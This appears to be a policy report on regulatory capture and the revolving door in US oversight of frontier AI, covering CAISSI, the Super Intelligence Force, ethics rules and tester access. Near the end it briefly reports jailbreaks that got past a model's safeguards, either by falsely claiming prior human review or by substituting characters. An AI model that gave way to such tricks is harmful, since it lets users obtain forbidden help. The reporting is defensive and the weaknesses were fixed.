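The Atomic Energy Commission is a weaker example of capture by companies than people usually assume. Congress had openly ordered it to promote the industry, and in the 1950s it pressed hesitant electricity companies to build reactors. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, an accuser would struggle to show that companies caused the commission's leniency. A regulator that must also promote its industry may be lenient even if no company tries to influence it, so a designer should avoid combining the two duties.

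### CAISSI's place in the Commerce Department

CAISSI, the American centre that tests frontier models, has a milder version of the same problem. It is part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business, but its job is to look for dangers in the products of some of the country's most valuable companies. Within the department, it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but cannot make companies follow them.

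The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023, days after an executive order on AI safety that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. His administration renamed it in June 2025, a change that Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls "more than cosmetic". Its present name followed an order of September 29, 2026, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), NIST soon posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The centre has thus changed its name and emphasis as successive presidents wished. In its June plan, OpenAI asks Congress to make the centre a permanent institution with clear statutory powers, which it still lacks.

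Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together reported spending more than half the centre's yearly allocation on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Khan, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implies about $100 million a year. Khan thinks computing power would cost less than secure facilities and experts, whom the labs can pay far more.

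It has also lacked stable leadership. The administration appointed Collin Burns in April 2026, but he lasted less than a week. His successor, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration did not say why. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been interim head since then. An acting head with another full-time job is poorly placed to resist pressure from companies or superiors.

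In late 2024 the centre and the British institute published joint findings on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. More recently the centre has published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though NDTV notes that it has revealed little about its methods. By August Congress was asking why its reports on American models had stopped. A government may have security reasons for publishing only the weaknesses of foreign models, but the practice also suits American labs.

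In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The new reporting arrangement also can't explain the halt to publication, because the press had already reported the halt in June.

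Critics worry that political appointees will influence findings on matters such as hacking and bioweapons, or soften them to please the technology industry. Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, since an office can't protect the public if nobody consults it. But in November the centre still had its $10 million allocation and no permanent director. The public would also gain little from a better-funded centre if its findings went only to the White House.

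The informality may matter more than the closeness. OpenAI's plan would also raise the centre's standing by having its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member, while the White House coordinated staff and resources. If Congress wrote that arrangement into law, lawmakers would know whom to question when a finding changed. With an informal line, an official can ask for a change without leaving a record, so nobody could later prove who caused it.

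The British institute shows that money alone doesn't make an overseer independent. It has about eight times the budget, which lets it do more of its own testing and rely less on what companies tell it. But it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers can redirect it. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and gave it more work on crime and national security. On the same day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic.

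### The Super Intelligence Force

The main White House body for AI is now the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

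Trump's announcement gave the Force the task of keeping America ahead in AI. Its leaders have also told labs they will not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. The Force therefore has to both promote and police the industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, but without a statute, public hearings or published decisions.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology, which ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules. They asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who attacked Amodei's plan for audits and pauses,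 co-chairs the council.

Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the White House accord, the voluntary promise six technology companies signed in September. Michael is building the system through which labs will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The government needs this information quickly, but Michael's department also buys AI and has quarrelled with Anthropic. A jailbreak report explains how to make a model do something its maker forbids, so it may interest a military customer as much as a safety official. The system could send these reports first to a civilian office, which would decide what the Pentagon needs to see.

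The companies also have good access. On December 3 members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the accord (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By December 31 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By January 31, 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The companies write those standards and choose the auditors, and as of November the administration had not said how it would check the results.

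The White House also said the Force and the companies agreed that recent discoveries in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". That may well be true of Anthropic's attack on encryption, but the code-breaking agencies and the companies that made the discoveries both have a stake in the assessment, so outsiders have good reason to want one from someone else.

Capture in either direction is possible here. The intelligence chief leads the Force and a Pentagon official runs its reporting system, so security agencies could use the Force to gain control over the labs. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that such appointments present model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. But the Force has not made any rules yet, and the accord lets the companies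 police themselves. Judging by the first two months, the companies have had little reason to object.

### Splitting oversight between several bodies

A government can also divide oversight between bodies so that capturing one of them isn't enough. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort made a formal argument for this in 1999. In their model, a regulator's job is to find out what a firm knows about itself and the government does not. A dishonest regulator can hide a finding in return for a favour, so the government has to make honesty worth at least as much to the regulator as the favour. If two regulators each learn only part of the truth, neither can offer to hide all of it, so each can demand only a smaller favour. The government can then keep both honest at a lower cost.

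As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an early release is worth $100 million to a lab, and either of two findings would stop it, one about what the model can do and the other about whether its safeguards hold. If one overseer has both findings, its silence is worth up to $100 million to the lab. Now suppose two overseers have one finding each, and the lab thinks there is an even chance that the second will speak up. Buying the first overseer's silence then gives the lab only a half chance of an early release, so it is worth at most $50 million. The lab could also offer a future job or continued access to its models instead of cash.

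If the regulators are honest to begin with, splitting them only duplicates work. Splitting them also doesn't help if the two bodies strike a deal with each other or obey the same superior. The last condition matters most for the present American arrangement, in which apparently separate bodies mostly obey the same superior.

Half a dozen federal bodies now share responsibility for AI. CAISSI tests models, another part of the Commerce Department licenses exports, the NSA decides which models count as frontier models, and the Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy. The Justice Department added its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will work with Clayton to protect the technology from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The Federal Trade Commission has sent civil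 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI while its chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which negotiates with both companies. The president can dismiss almost all of these officials at will, so a company that wins his support may not need anyone else's.

This arrangement still has the drawbacks of a split. One example is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched on July 14. Under the order that created it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Gold Eagle is supposed to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and set priorities for patches. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together with volunteers from industry. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes an official who said it should keep people from wasting effort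 on the same vulnerabilities.

Yet the government already had a national vulnerability database at NIST and a separate system for numbering flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with existing programmes. CAISSI, the civilian office with the most relevant test results on how well models can attack computers, had no formal place in the project. NDTV lists the Commerce Department as a participant, but the National Law Review and Gold do not, so the whole department may have been left out.

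Such confusion can help companies, because a lab can take its case to the friendliest office, and each office can assume that another is checking the lab. It can also harm them. Gold describes calls across the industry for more consistent rules after the White House improvised restrictions on new models. But companies that ask for a single overseer may want predictability, an overseer they can influence more easily, or both.

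Khan warns that a single centre that had to evaluate models, write standards, certify assessors and invent new measurements at once would probably do several of these badly, because they all need the same few experts.

It is best to divide oversight between bodies that answer to different people. California and New York already provide such a division, because no president can dismiss their officials. OpenAI's plan would end it by having Congress override state laws on the same risks once a federal framework is in place. Khan objects that if Congress removes the state laws before the federal tests work, nobody will be enforcing anything. Laffont and Martimort's argument counts against the plan even if the federal framework works well, because the states would no longer be a second overseer. The UK institute gives a weaker form of the same protection, because it tests some American models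 and answers to a different government.

Congress could make a smaller division modeled on the 1974 split, leaving the promotion of AI with the Commerce Department and moving testing to a body with its own budget, a duty to publish and a director with a fixed term. Security agencies would lend it staff, secure computers and intelligence but would not decide what it reported.

### Does the direction of capture change with the depth of control?

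The evidence is mixed on whether companies tend to capture the overseer when state control is light, as in voluntary testing, and security agencies tend to capture the companies when it is heavy, as in direct state direction. If this pattern held, a designer could concentrate on the companies first and the agencies later.

At the voluntary testing step, the clearest changes to the overseer came from the state. The administration dismissed one of CAISI's directors, reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings, and is said to have drawn its staff towards the White House. OpenAI, meanwhile, asked for the centre to get more money and support. The administration may have acted to benefit the industry, as critics fear, but nobody has shown that it did. Security agencies are already closely involved in this step through the NSA's secret benchmark and the Pentagon's reporting system.

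Companies can also shape a voluntary tester more quietly, by helping to write its tests. OpenAI's plan would have CAISSI develop methods with the labs, including ways to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Khan argues that a neutral law would in practice be an industry regime if industry wrote its benchmarks. Khan recommends that CAISSI consult industry, publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. This argument supports the idea that companies have the advantage at the shallow steps, but Khan is warning about a proposal, not describing something that has happened.

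The state laws on safety frameworks, the main evidence at the step of mandatory reporting, show influence by companies but not capture.

The expectation fails most clearly for approval before release. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly, a power as deep as any now proposed for AI, and the airlines already in the market benefited. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, was also lenient towards their builders. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic was a counterexample for a few weeks, although another American company reportedly prompted it.

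Cases where the state directly instructs a company fit the expectation better. General Electric ran the Atomic Energy Commission's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, under contract. In December 1949 the plant deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plants. The public had not approved the release, and the people living downwind learned of it only in 1986, when the government published old documents.

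These cases suggest that deeper control gives companies more reason to capture an overseer that can license them, and gives agencies more means to capture a company they can direct. Secrecy probably predicts capture by agencies better than depth of control does. An agency that tests in secret can gain influence over a lab at the first step, while a licensing office that must publish its reasons would find this harder even at the third. The cases are few, almost all American, and well known partly because something went wrong, so they can disprove a simple rule but not establish a new one.

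The overseer should therefore be protected against both kinds of capture before it gains each new power. OpenAI's plan partly meets this condition, since it would give CAISSI new duties only as it gained the staff and money for them. But the plan would require CAISSI to evaluate a model before its public release without letting it stop the release. If CAISSI missed its deadline, the lab could go ahead without penalty, so anyone who wanted weaker oversight could get it by underfunding CAISSI. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release, which would give testing real force but make the office a much more attractive target for capture. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should bring a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Cutting the overseer's budget would then delay releases, giving the labs a reason to oppose the cuts.

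## Rules for people who move between AI companies and government

The labs employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so an overseer has to recruit from them, and its own staff could earn far more by joining one. The labs also want people who know how Washington buys, classifies and regulates technology. Critics call this movement between government and companies the revolving door. A total ban would leave the overseer with few people able to do the job, so whoever writes the rules has to decide which moves to restrict and how much recruitment to give up in return.

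### From government to the labs

OpenAI has recruited former officials from the security agencies. Paul Nakasone, a general and former director of the National Security Agency, retired in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. He also joined its new Safety and Security Committee, as NBC New York's *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* reported. The committee was already consulting Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the same agency, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board* (2024). In 2025 Alexis Bonnell, former chief information officer of the Air Force Research Laboratory, announced that she was joining OpenAI about a month after leaving the laboratory (her account is in MeriTalk's *Alexis Bonnell Departs AFRL, Heads to OpenAI*).

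The most senior recruit is Dan Driscoll, who resigned as Army secretary in September 2026 after months of tension with Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon. Two months later, OpenAI announced that he would be its senior counselor for national security modernization. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, thinks the company hires significant officials to strengthen its business with government agencies (Rogelberg, 2026). Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a team that studies the risks of frontier AI and the relationship between labs and governments (The Next Web, 2026).

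The largest count of such moves comes from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior officials in the AI industry on August 3. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the number above 100, with 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. OpenAI's 22 include Sasha Baker, who served at the Pentagon and the National Security Council and now works on national security policy, and Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official who runs the company's national security partnerships with the government. Anthropic's 14 include Tarun Chhabra, also from the National Security Council, and Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now heads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

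The researchers searched for former officials who now work in AI, so their numbers don't show what share of Biden's officials went there. They counted people at chip makers, consultancies, lobby groups and venture capital firms as well as labs. They left out Trump's officials because they aim to keep the people they counted out of the next Democratic administration. They also accept that cuts to the civil service may have pushed some career officials out.

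Hiring former officials from one party can annoy the other. Anthropic's recruitment of several former Biden staffers aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. In February 2026 Anthropic gave a board seat to Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who had been a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. He helped oversee technology and regulatory policy in the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026).

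Lawmakers and congressional staff also move to military companies. Mecklin (2026), in *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition*, traced former members and senior staff of the two armed services committees over the decade to 2025. Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years* puts the totals at 21 lawmakers and 10 staffers. One of the lawmakers, Mike Gallagher, became an executive at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the armed forces. Christian Brose, a former Senate staff director, is chief strategy officer of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Mecklin notes that his tally excludes everyone who left the Pentagon, so it covers only a small part of the movement.

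### From companies and investors into government

More investors and executives than researchers have moved from industry into government. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) names Steve Feinberg, the deputy head of the Pentagon, who co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI, a defence AI company, and Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril. David Sacks, who also invests in defence technology, advised the White House on AI before moving to the president's science council.

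Some people keep their company jobs while they serve. In 2025 the Army's chief of staff swore in four technology executives as reserve officers: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Bob McGrew, who had worked at OpenAI, and Kevin Weil, whom OpenAI had hired as chief product officer a year earlier. They joined the Executive Innovation Corps, a unit meant to bring new technology into the military. Special government employees, a federal category, may also keep private jobs but may work for the government for no more than 130 days a year, as Fortune (2025) explained when one of Elon Musk's executives reached the limit.

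Advisory boards are another way into government. At least eight of the 15 new members of the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board have close ties to the defence industry or to foreign governments, according to Truthout's *Half the Members of Trump's New Pentagon Policy Board*. One is Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs both Anduril and the super PAC Leading the Future. In 2003, a watchdog had already found that nine of the board's 30 members had ties to companies with large contracts.

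A company's funders can have influence without the company hiring or lending anyone. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in Biden's White House, used a little-known law to bring in staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Critics call this a conflict of interest, but it may equally show that few people worked on AI policy in 2021 and that one funder had paid for much of the field.

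### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Researchers have proposed two main theories of how the prospect of a private job affects officials. One is that officials are lenient with companies that might hire them. The other is that they enforce the rules harder, because private employers pay for skill and a tough record is the best proof of it. A variant of the skill theory is that officials may favour complicated rules, since companies will pay more for someone who can explain them.

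The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other applicants. Examiners have little say over which applications they receive, so it is unlikely that they simply got those firms' best inventions. They were also lenient with other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

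Ed deHaan and three co-authors found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had been tougher on average if they later left for private law firms. The study followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by how much of the investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. It also found some signs of leniency in a smaller group.

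David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large set of published CVs to study the movement of staff in and out of American banking regulators. Regulators lost more people to the private sector when banks were booming, and the best educated stayed for the shortest time. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense, which fits the idea that companies hire officials for their knowledge of the rules. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, we would expect people to leave after periods of weak enforcement.

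In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that about 1,700 former senior defence officials had gone to work for defence companies within five years of leaving, according to *Slowing the Pentagon's Revolving Door* (2026). Fisher's study for the Quincy Institute, *March of the Four–Stars*, found that 26 of the 32 four-star officers who retired between mid-2018 and mid-2023 went on to work in the arms industry. These counts show how common such moves are, but not whether anyone made a different decision in office because of the job that followed.

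The patent study applies best to AI. Like patent examiners, model testers make judgments that outsiders can't easily check, and the companies they judge may later offer them jobs. There are only about five frontier labs, so nearly all of the testers' obvious future employers are companies they test. But examiners decide many cases alone, whereas a team tests each model, which makes it harder for one person's bias to change the result. Tabakovic and Wollmann used statistics to find bias among patent examiners, but nobody could do the same for model testers because they test only a few models a year.

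The SEC study applies less well here because those lawyers went to firms that defend companies, and a defence firm wants someone who has won cases. A lab has reason to hire a tester who finds serious flaws, since it needs people with that skill. It has much less reason to hire one who publicises the flaws or advises the government to delay a release. Government testers who hope to work at a lab may therefore have an incentive to test thoroughly but report their findings quietly. If a large independent auditing industry develops, the SEC findings will become more relevant, because testers will be able to work for firms that profit from a reputation for rigour.

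The banking study's warning about timing is relevant to AI, which is in a boom. An overseer may lose its best people just when the labs release the most powerful models, even if none of those people ever did a lab a favour. The government is already losing technology staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, both planned to leave.

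### What a hire can bring into the lab

All of these studies examine what companies gain from officials. A former official can also bring an agency's priorities and contacts into a company, but there is much less research on this.

OpenAI said Driscoll will advise its leaders, work with governments and other partners, and help its own teams understand what national security organisations need, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). What he will teach those teams is probably mostly ordinary customer knowledge, which is also why firms that sell to hospitals hire nurses. His former post as Army secretary gives him no authority over OpenAI's staff.

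The risk is greater when the person still depends on the agency. Someone with a security clearance has a reason to stay on good terms with the government, which can withdraw it. The four reserve officers have the strongest tie, because they hold commissions while their companies or industry sell to the armed forces. A lab executive who is also a reserve officer may learn about a military need in confidence and steer research towards it without being free to tell colleagues why.

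Nakasone's seat on the safety committee is harder to judge. OpenAI said it wanted his knowledge of cybersecurity, and a former head of the NSA should know a lot about how foreign spies might steal a model. But the committee also reviews the company's safeguards, and his former agency now decides which models count as frontier models. An agency that wanted a lab to keep a dangerous capability available for its own use would have a sympathetic contact on the committee.

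Proving capture would require showing that the agency used its former official to change the lab's research or safety policy. Nobody has shown this, and the order of events is some evidence against it. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, five months before Nakasone joined, and formed a partnership with Anduril later that year. The company seems to have decided to do defence work first and then hired people who could help.

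The government can also become dependent on the companies. Gonzalez, in a 2024 paper from Brown University's Watson Institute, warned that growing contracts with technology firms would leave defence officials relying on the goodwill of technology leaders for basic functions. An official who expects to work for one of those leaders has even more reason to keep that goodwill.

### What American law already forbids

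American law mostly restricts what former officials may do for a new employer and rarely stops them from taking the job. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, that they personally worked on. Senior officials may not lobby their former department for one year, or two years for cabinet members. A 2017 law bars the Pentagon's most senior officers and civilians from lobbying the department for one or two years, including behind-the-scenes preparation. A procurement rule goes furthest, barring officials who played a leading part in a contract worth more than $10 million from accepting pay from that contractor for a year.

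These rules let Driscoll join OpenAI after two months. He cannot yet lobby his old department, but he can teach the company how the Army approaches software. As secretary he had pushed the Army to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems, a change that favours companies like OpenAI. He may have sincerely believed in this change, as many military reformers do, and he may also have expected a job in the industry, but the law doesn't require anyone to investigate his motives.

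The restrictions have no effect on Liddell, who had been out of government for five years. They also do little to limit someone like Ball, whose value to OpenAI probably lies in his ideas and his knowledge of how policy gets made.

Presidents have added their own pledges, but the next president can cancel them. Biden's appointees signed one that lengthened some of the limits, and Trump revoked the order behind it on his first day back in office. Former officials could then treat the pledge as voluntary. Responsible Statecraft reported that Derek Chollet, chief of staff to Biden's defence secretary, went to the bank JPMorgan less than two months after leaving office. Pledges therefore protect the public least when the presidency changes hands, which is usually when the signers start looking for jobs.

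### Longer waits, divestment and recusal

A longer cooling-off period is the most common proposal. Mecklin notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has three times since 2019 introduced a bill to tighten the Pentagon's rules, and it has never passed. The idea has support outside her party, since the libertarian Cato Institute also dislikes the revolving door.

The closest American model for AI comes from banking, where senior examiners may not work for a bank they recently supervised until a year after they leave. France goes further and bars officials for three years from joining companies they oversaw or dealt with on contracts. Either kind of rule would suit model testers better than a lobbying ban, because a tester is valuable to a lab for what they know, not for their contacts in government. The patent study found that examiners favoured firms that might have hired them, which suggests that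 the rule should cover every frontier lab, not only the one whose model the tester worked on last.

Restricting the jobs officials can take after leaving government makes recruitment harder. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found in federal pay records that salaries cluster just below the level at which post-employment restrictions begin. In agencies with broad powers over well-paid industries, they estimated that about a third of regulators gave up some pay to stay below that level. Officials evidently value the option to move to industry, so some will refuse a job that takes it away.

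The length of the ban should also match the length of service. Chris Fall ran CAISSI for about three months, and a two-year ban after a three-month job would put off almost anyone. A government could instead pay people during the ban. If ten testers left in a year on salaries of $190,000, paying each of them for a year would cost $1.9 million, nearly a fifth of CAISSI's $10 million allocation. That is a lot of money for the centre, but very little compared with the harm from a bad decision about a model.

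Divestment means selling investments that create a conflict of interest, and it applies to people entering government. Officials who divest can usually postpone the tax on their gains. It is a crime for federal officials to take part in a decision that affects their own financial interests or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. But the White House can waive this ban, and in 2025 it gave David Sacks waivers that let him work on cryptocurrency and AI policy while he kept some of his investments.

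Full divestment is most expensive for lab researchers, the recruits an oversight agency needs most. Much of their pay comes as company shares that they receive over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. If a researcher had to give up $3 million in shares to take a government job at $190,000, few would accept, and those who did might be unusually public-spirited or unusually critical of their old employer. Letting them keep shares in a blind trust wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because they would still know which company they owned shares in.

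Recusal, which means stepping aside from particular decisions, is less burdensome. Federal ethics rules generally require new officials to stay out of specific matters that involve an employer they left within the past year. But the rule doesn't cover general policy, so a former lab employee with no remaining shares may still help write a testing standard for the whole AI industry. The public also often can't tell whether an official has followed the rule, because the government publishes ethics agreements for Senate-confirmed officials, and the director of CAISSI isn't one of them.

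CAISI could publish every recusal with almost no effort, which would let a rival lab or a journalist notice a breach. Labs could publish recusals too. OpenAI could announce that Nakasone abstains from board decisions about the NSA, and companies that employ reserve officers could list the military projects those officers stay away from.

But disclosure alone doesn't remove a conflict. Chris Vieson, a former House staff director, is publicly registered as a lobbyist for Saronic, a maker of unmanned vessels. Responsible Statecraft found that he also sits on a national commission on the future of the Navy, which plans to test expanded use of unmanned systems. Mecklin told the same magazine that inspectors general and prosecutors should occasionally pursue an egregious case, because people will carry on until something "actually scares" them. Seven members of the armed services committees broke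 the law on reporting stock trades in 2026, generally by disclosing too late.

Rules for government employees also don't cover private overseers. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose job is to hold the company to its public mission. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust in January and then left it to become Anthropic's head of global affairs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. The trust had only four members. No federal cooling-off period applies to such a move, even though a trustee who may soon work for the company has the same incentive to go easy on it as a regulator in that position. American law does restrict the equivalent move in financial auditing, where an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous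 year.

### Pay and fixed terms

Higher pay reduces the temptation without banning anything. Congress already lets the SEC and the banking regulators pay above the normal federal scale, which is capped a little below $200,000 for most civil servants. It could do the same for CAISI, but the centre would need a much larger budget. Paying 20 technical staff $500,000 each, still low for a leading researcher at a lab, would use up the centre's entire allocation.

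Even if the government raised pay, AI companies would still outbid it. Higher pay can keep people who like the work and would leave only because they can't afford to stay. The banking study gives some support for this, because regulators lost the most staff when private employers were doing well. Higher pay would do little to keep people to whom a lab would offer several times as much, and their decisions may matter most.

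A director who serves a fixed five-year term, and whom nobody can dismiss for an unwelcome finding, has less to fear from a minister or from a company that complains to one. However, the government may be stuck with a poor choice. The protection also depends on the courts enforcing it, as President Trump's dismissal of Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission showed.

Fixed terms for ordinary staff have a different effect, because everyone who takes the job knows when they will need another one. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, hires programme managers for a few years at a time and expects them to go back to industry or universities. This brings in fresh expertise and suits an agency that funds research. At an agency that decides whether a company may release a product, the same practice would create a regular flow of staff between the regulator and the industry. A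 sensible compromise would be long terms for the people who sign off on findings and short terms for the specialists who build the tests.

### What excluding lab experience loses

A government can avoid these problems by refusing to hire people from labs. The case of Collin Burns gives some idea of what it would lose by doing so.

Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISSI in April 2026. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the government. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A Commerce official told Mitchell only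 that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts are compatible, and neither includes an official reason.

There were good reasons for caution. Anthropic's competitors submit their models to CAISI voluntarily, and a company such as xAI might well hesitate to give an unreleased model to someone who had recently worked for a rival. Burns would also have had to judge Anthropic's models while his friends and former colleagues were building the next ones.

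But a narrower rule could have dealt with most of this. Burns could have sold any shares, stayed out of tests of Anthropic's models for a year or two, and left those decisions to a deputy with the authority to make them. He could still have set the methods for testing the other companies. If the rule had also covered OpenAI, he would have had to stay out of decisions on two of the five main labs, which a chief scientist could manage more easily than a director.

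The centre lost someone with rare and relevant skills. Burns helped write one of the most widely used tests of what language models know, and at OpenAI he studied how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, a problem close to the one government testers face. Fall had run large science programmes and had valuable government experience, but he had not worked at a frontier lab.

Other overseers have accepted the risk of hiring from AI companies. In 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. At OpenAI, he had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nobody seems to have shown that either man favoured a former employer, but nobody has studied the question carefully.

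The administration also applied its standard unevenly. It kept Feinberg, Kratsios and Obadal, whose former companies invest in or sell to the armed forces, and it gave Sacks waivers. If Burns lost the job because of Anthropic, as the press reported, the objection was to one company rather than to industry ties in general. A written rule that treated all labs alike would have protected the public from a biased director and made it harder for the government to use appointments to punish a company it was fighting.

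The case may also discourage other researchers from leaving AI labs for CAISI. They already had to consider losing shares and taking lower pay, and now they also risk being dismissed within a week because of a former employer. The people most likely to accept those terms are those with no lab job or shares to give up, and they will often know less about the models they have to test.

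## Getting information the company or the agency would rather keep

Even a tester who understands frontier models can judge only what the lab shows them, and the public has to rely on what officials pass on. In the United States, labs and officials largely decide for themselves what to share.

### What American testers see

Two voluntary arrangements operate at once. CAISI has testing agreements with the five main American labs. The White House order of June 2, 2026 set up a separate review by the security agencies.

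| | CAISSI agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Major new models from five labs | Only models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
| How early | Before release and, under the first agreements, afterwards too | Up to 30 days before the lab gives the model to other trusted partners |
| Safeguards | Labs sometimes supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed | The order sets no rule |
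| Who may publish | CAISSI can, but it has stopped reporting on American models | Neither side has to publish anything |
| If a lab refuses | No legal penalty | No legal penalty, and the order rules out mandatory licensing |

Testers need versions of a model with reduced safeguards because a refusal hides whether the model could have helped. They also need the ordinary version, to see how easily users can get round the refusals. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), early work with Anthropic showed that users could get past its safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by substituting characters. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments.

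The review under the June order is narrower, so only the CAISSI agreements would cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the security agencies may build on CAISSI's evaluations, which would help because the 30-day review window is short. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says the original proposal was 90 days. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if the window proves too short, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or a major lab declines to take part.

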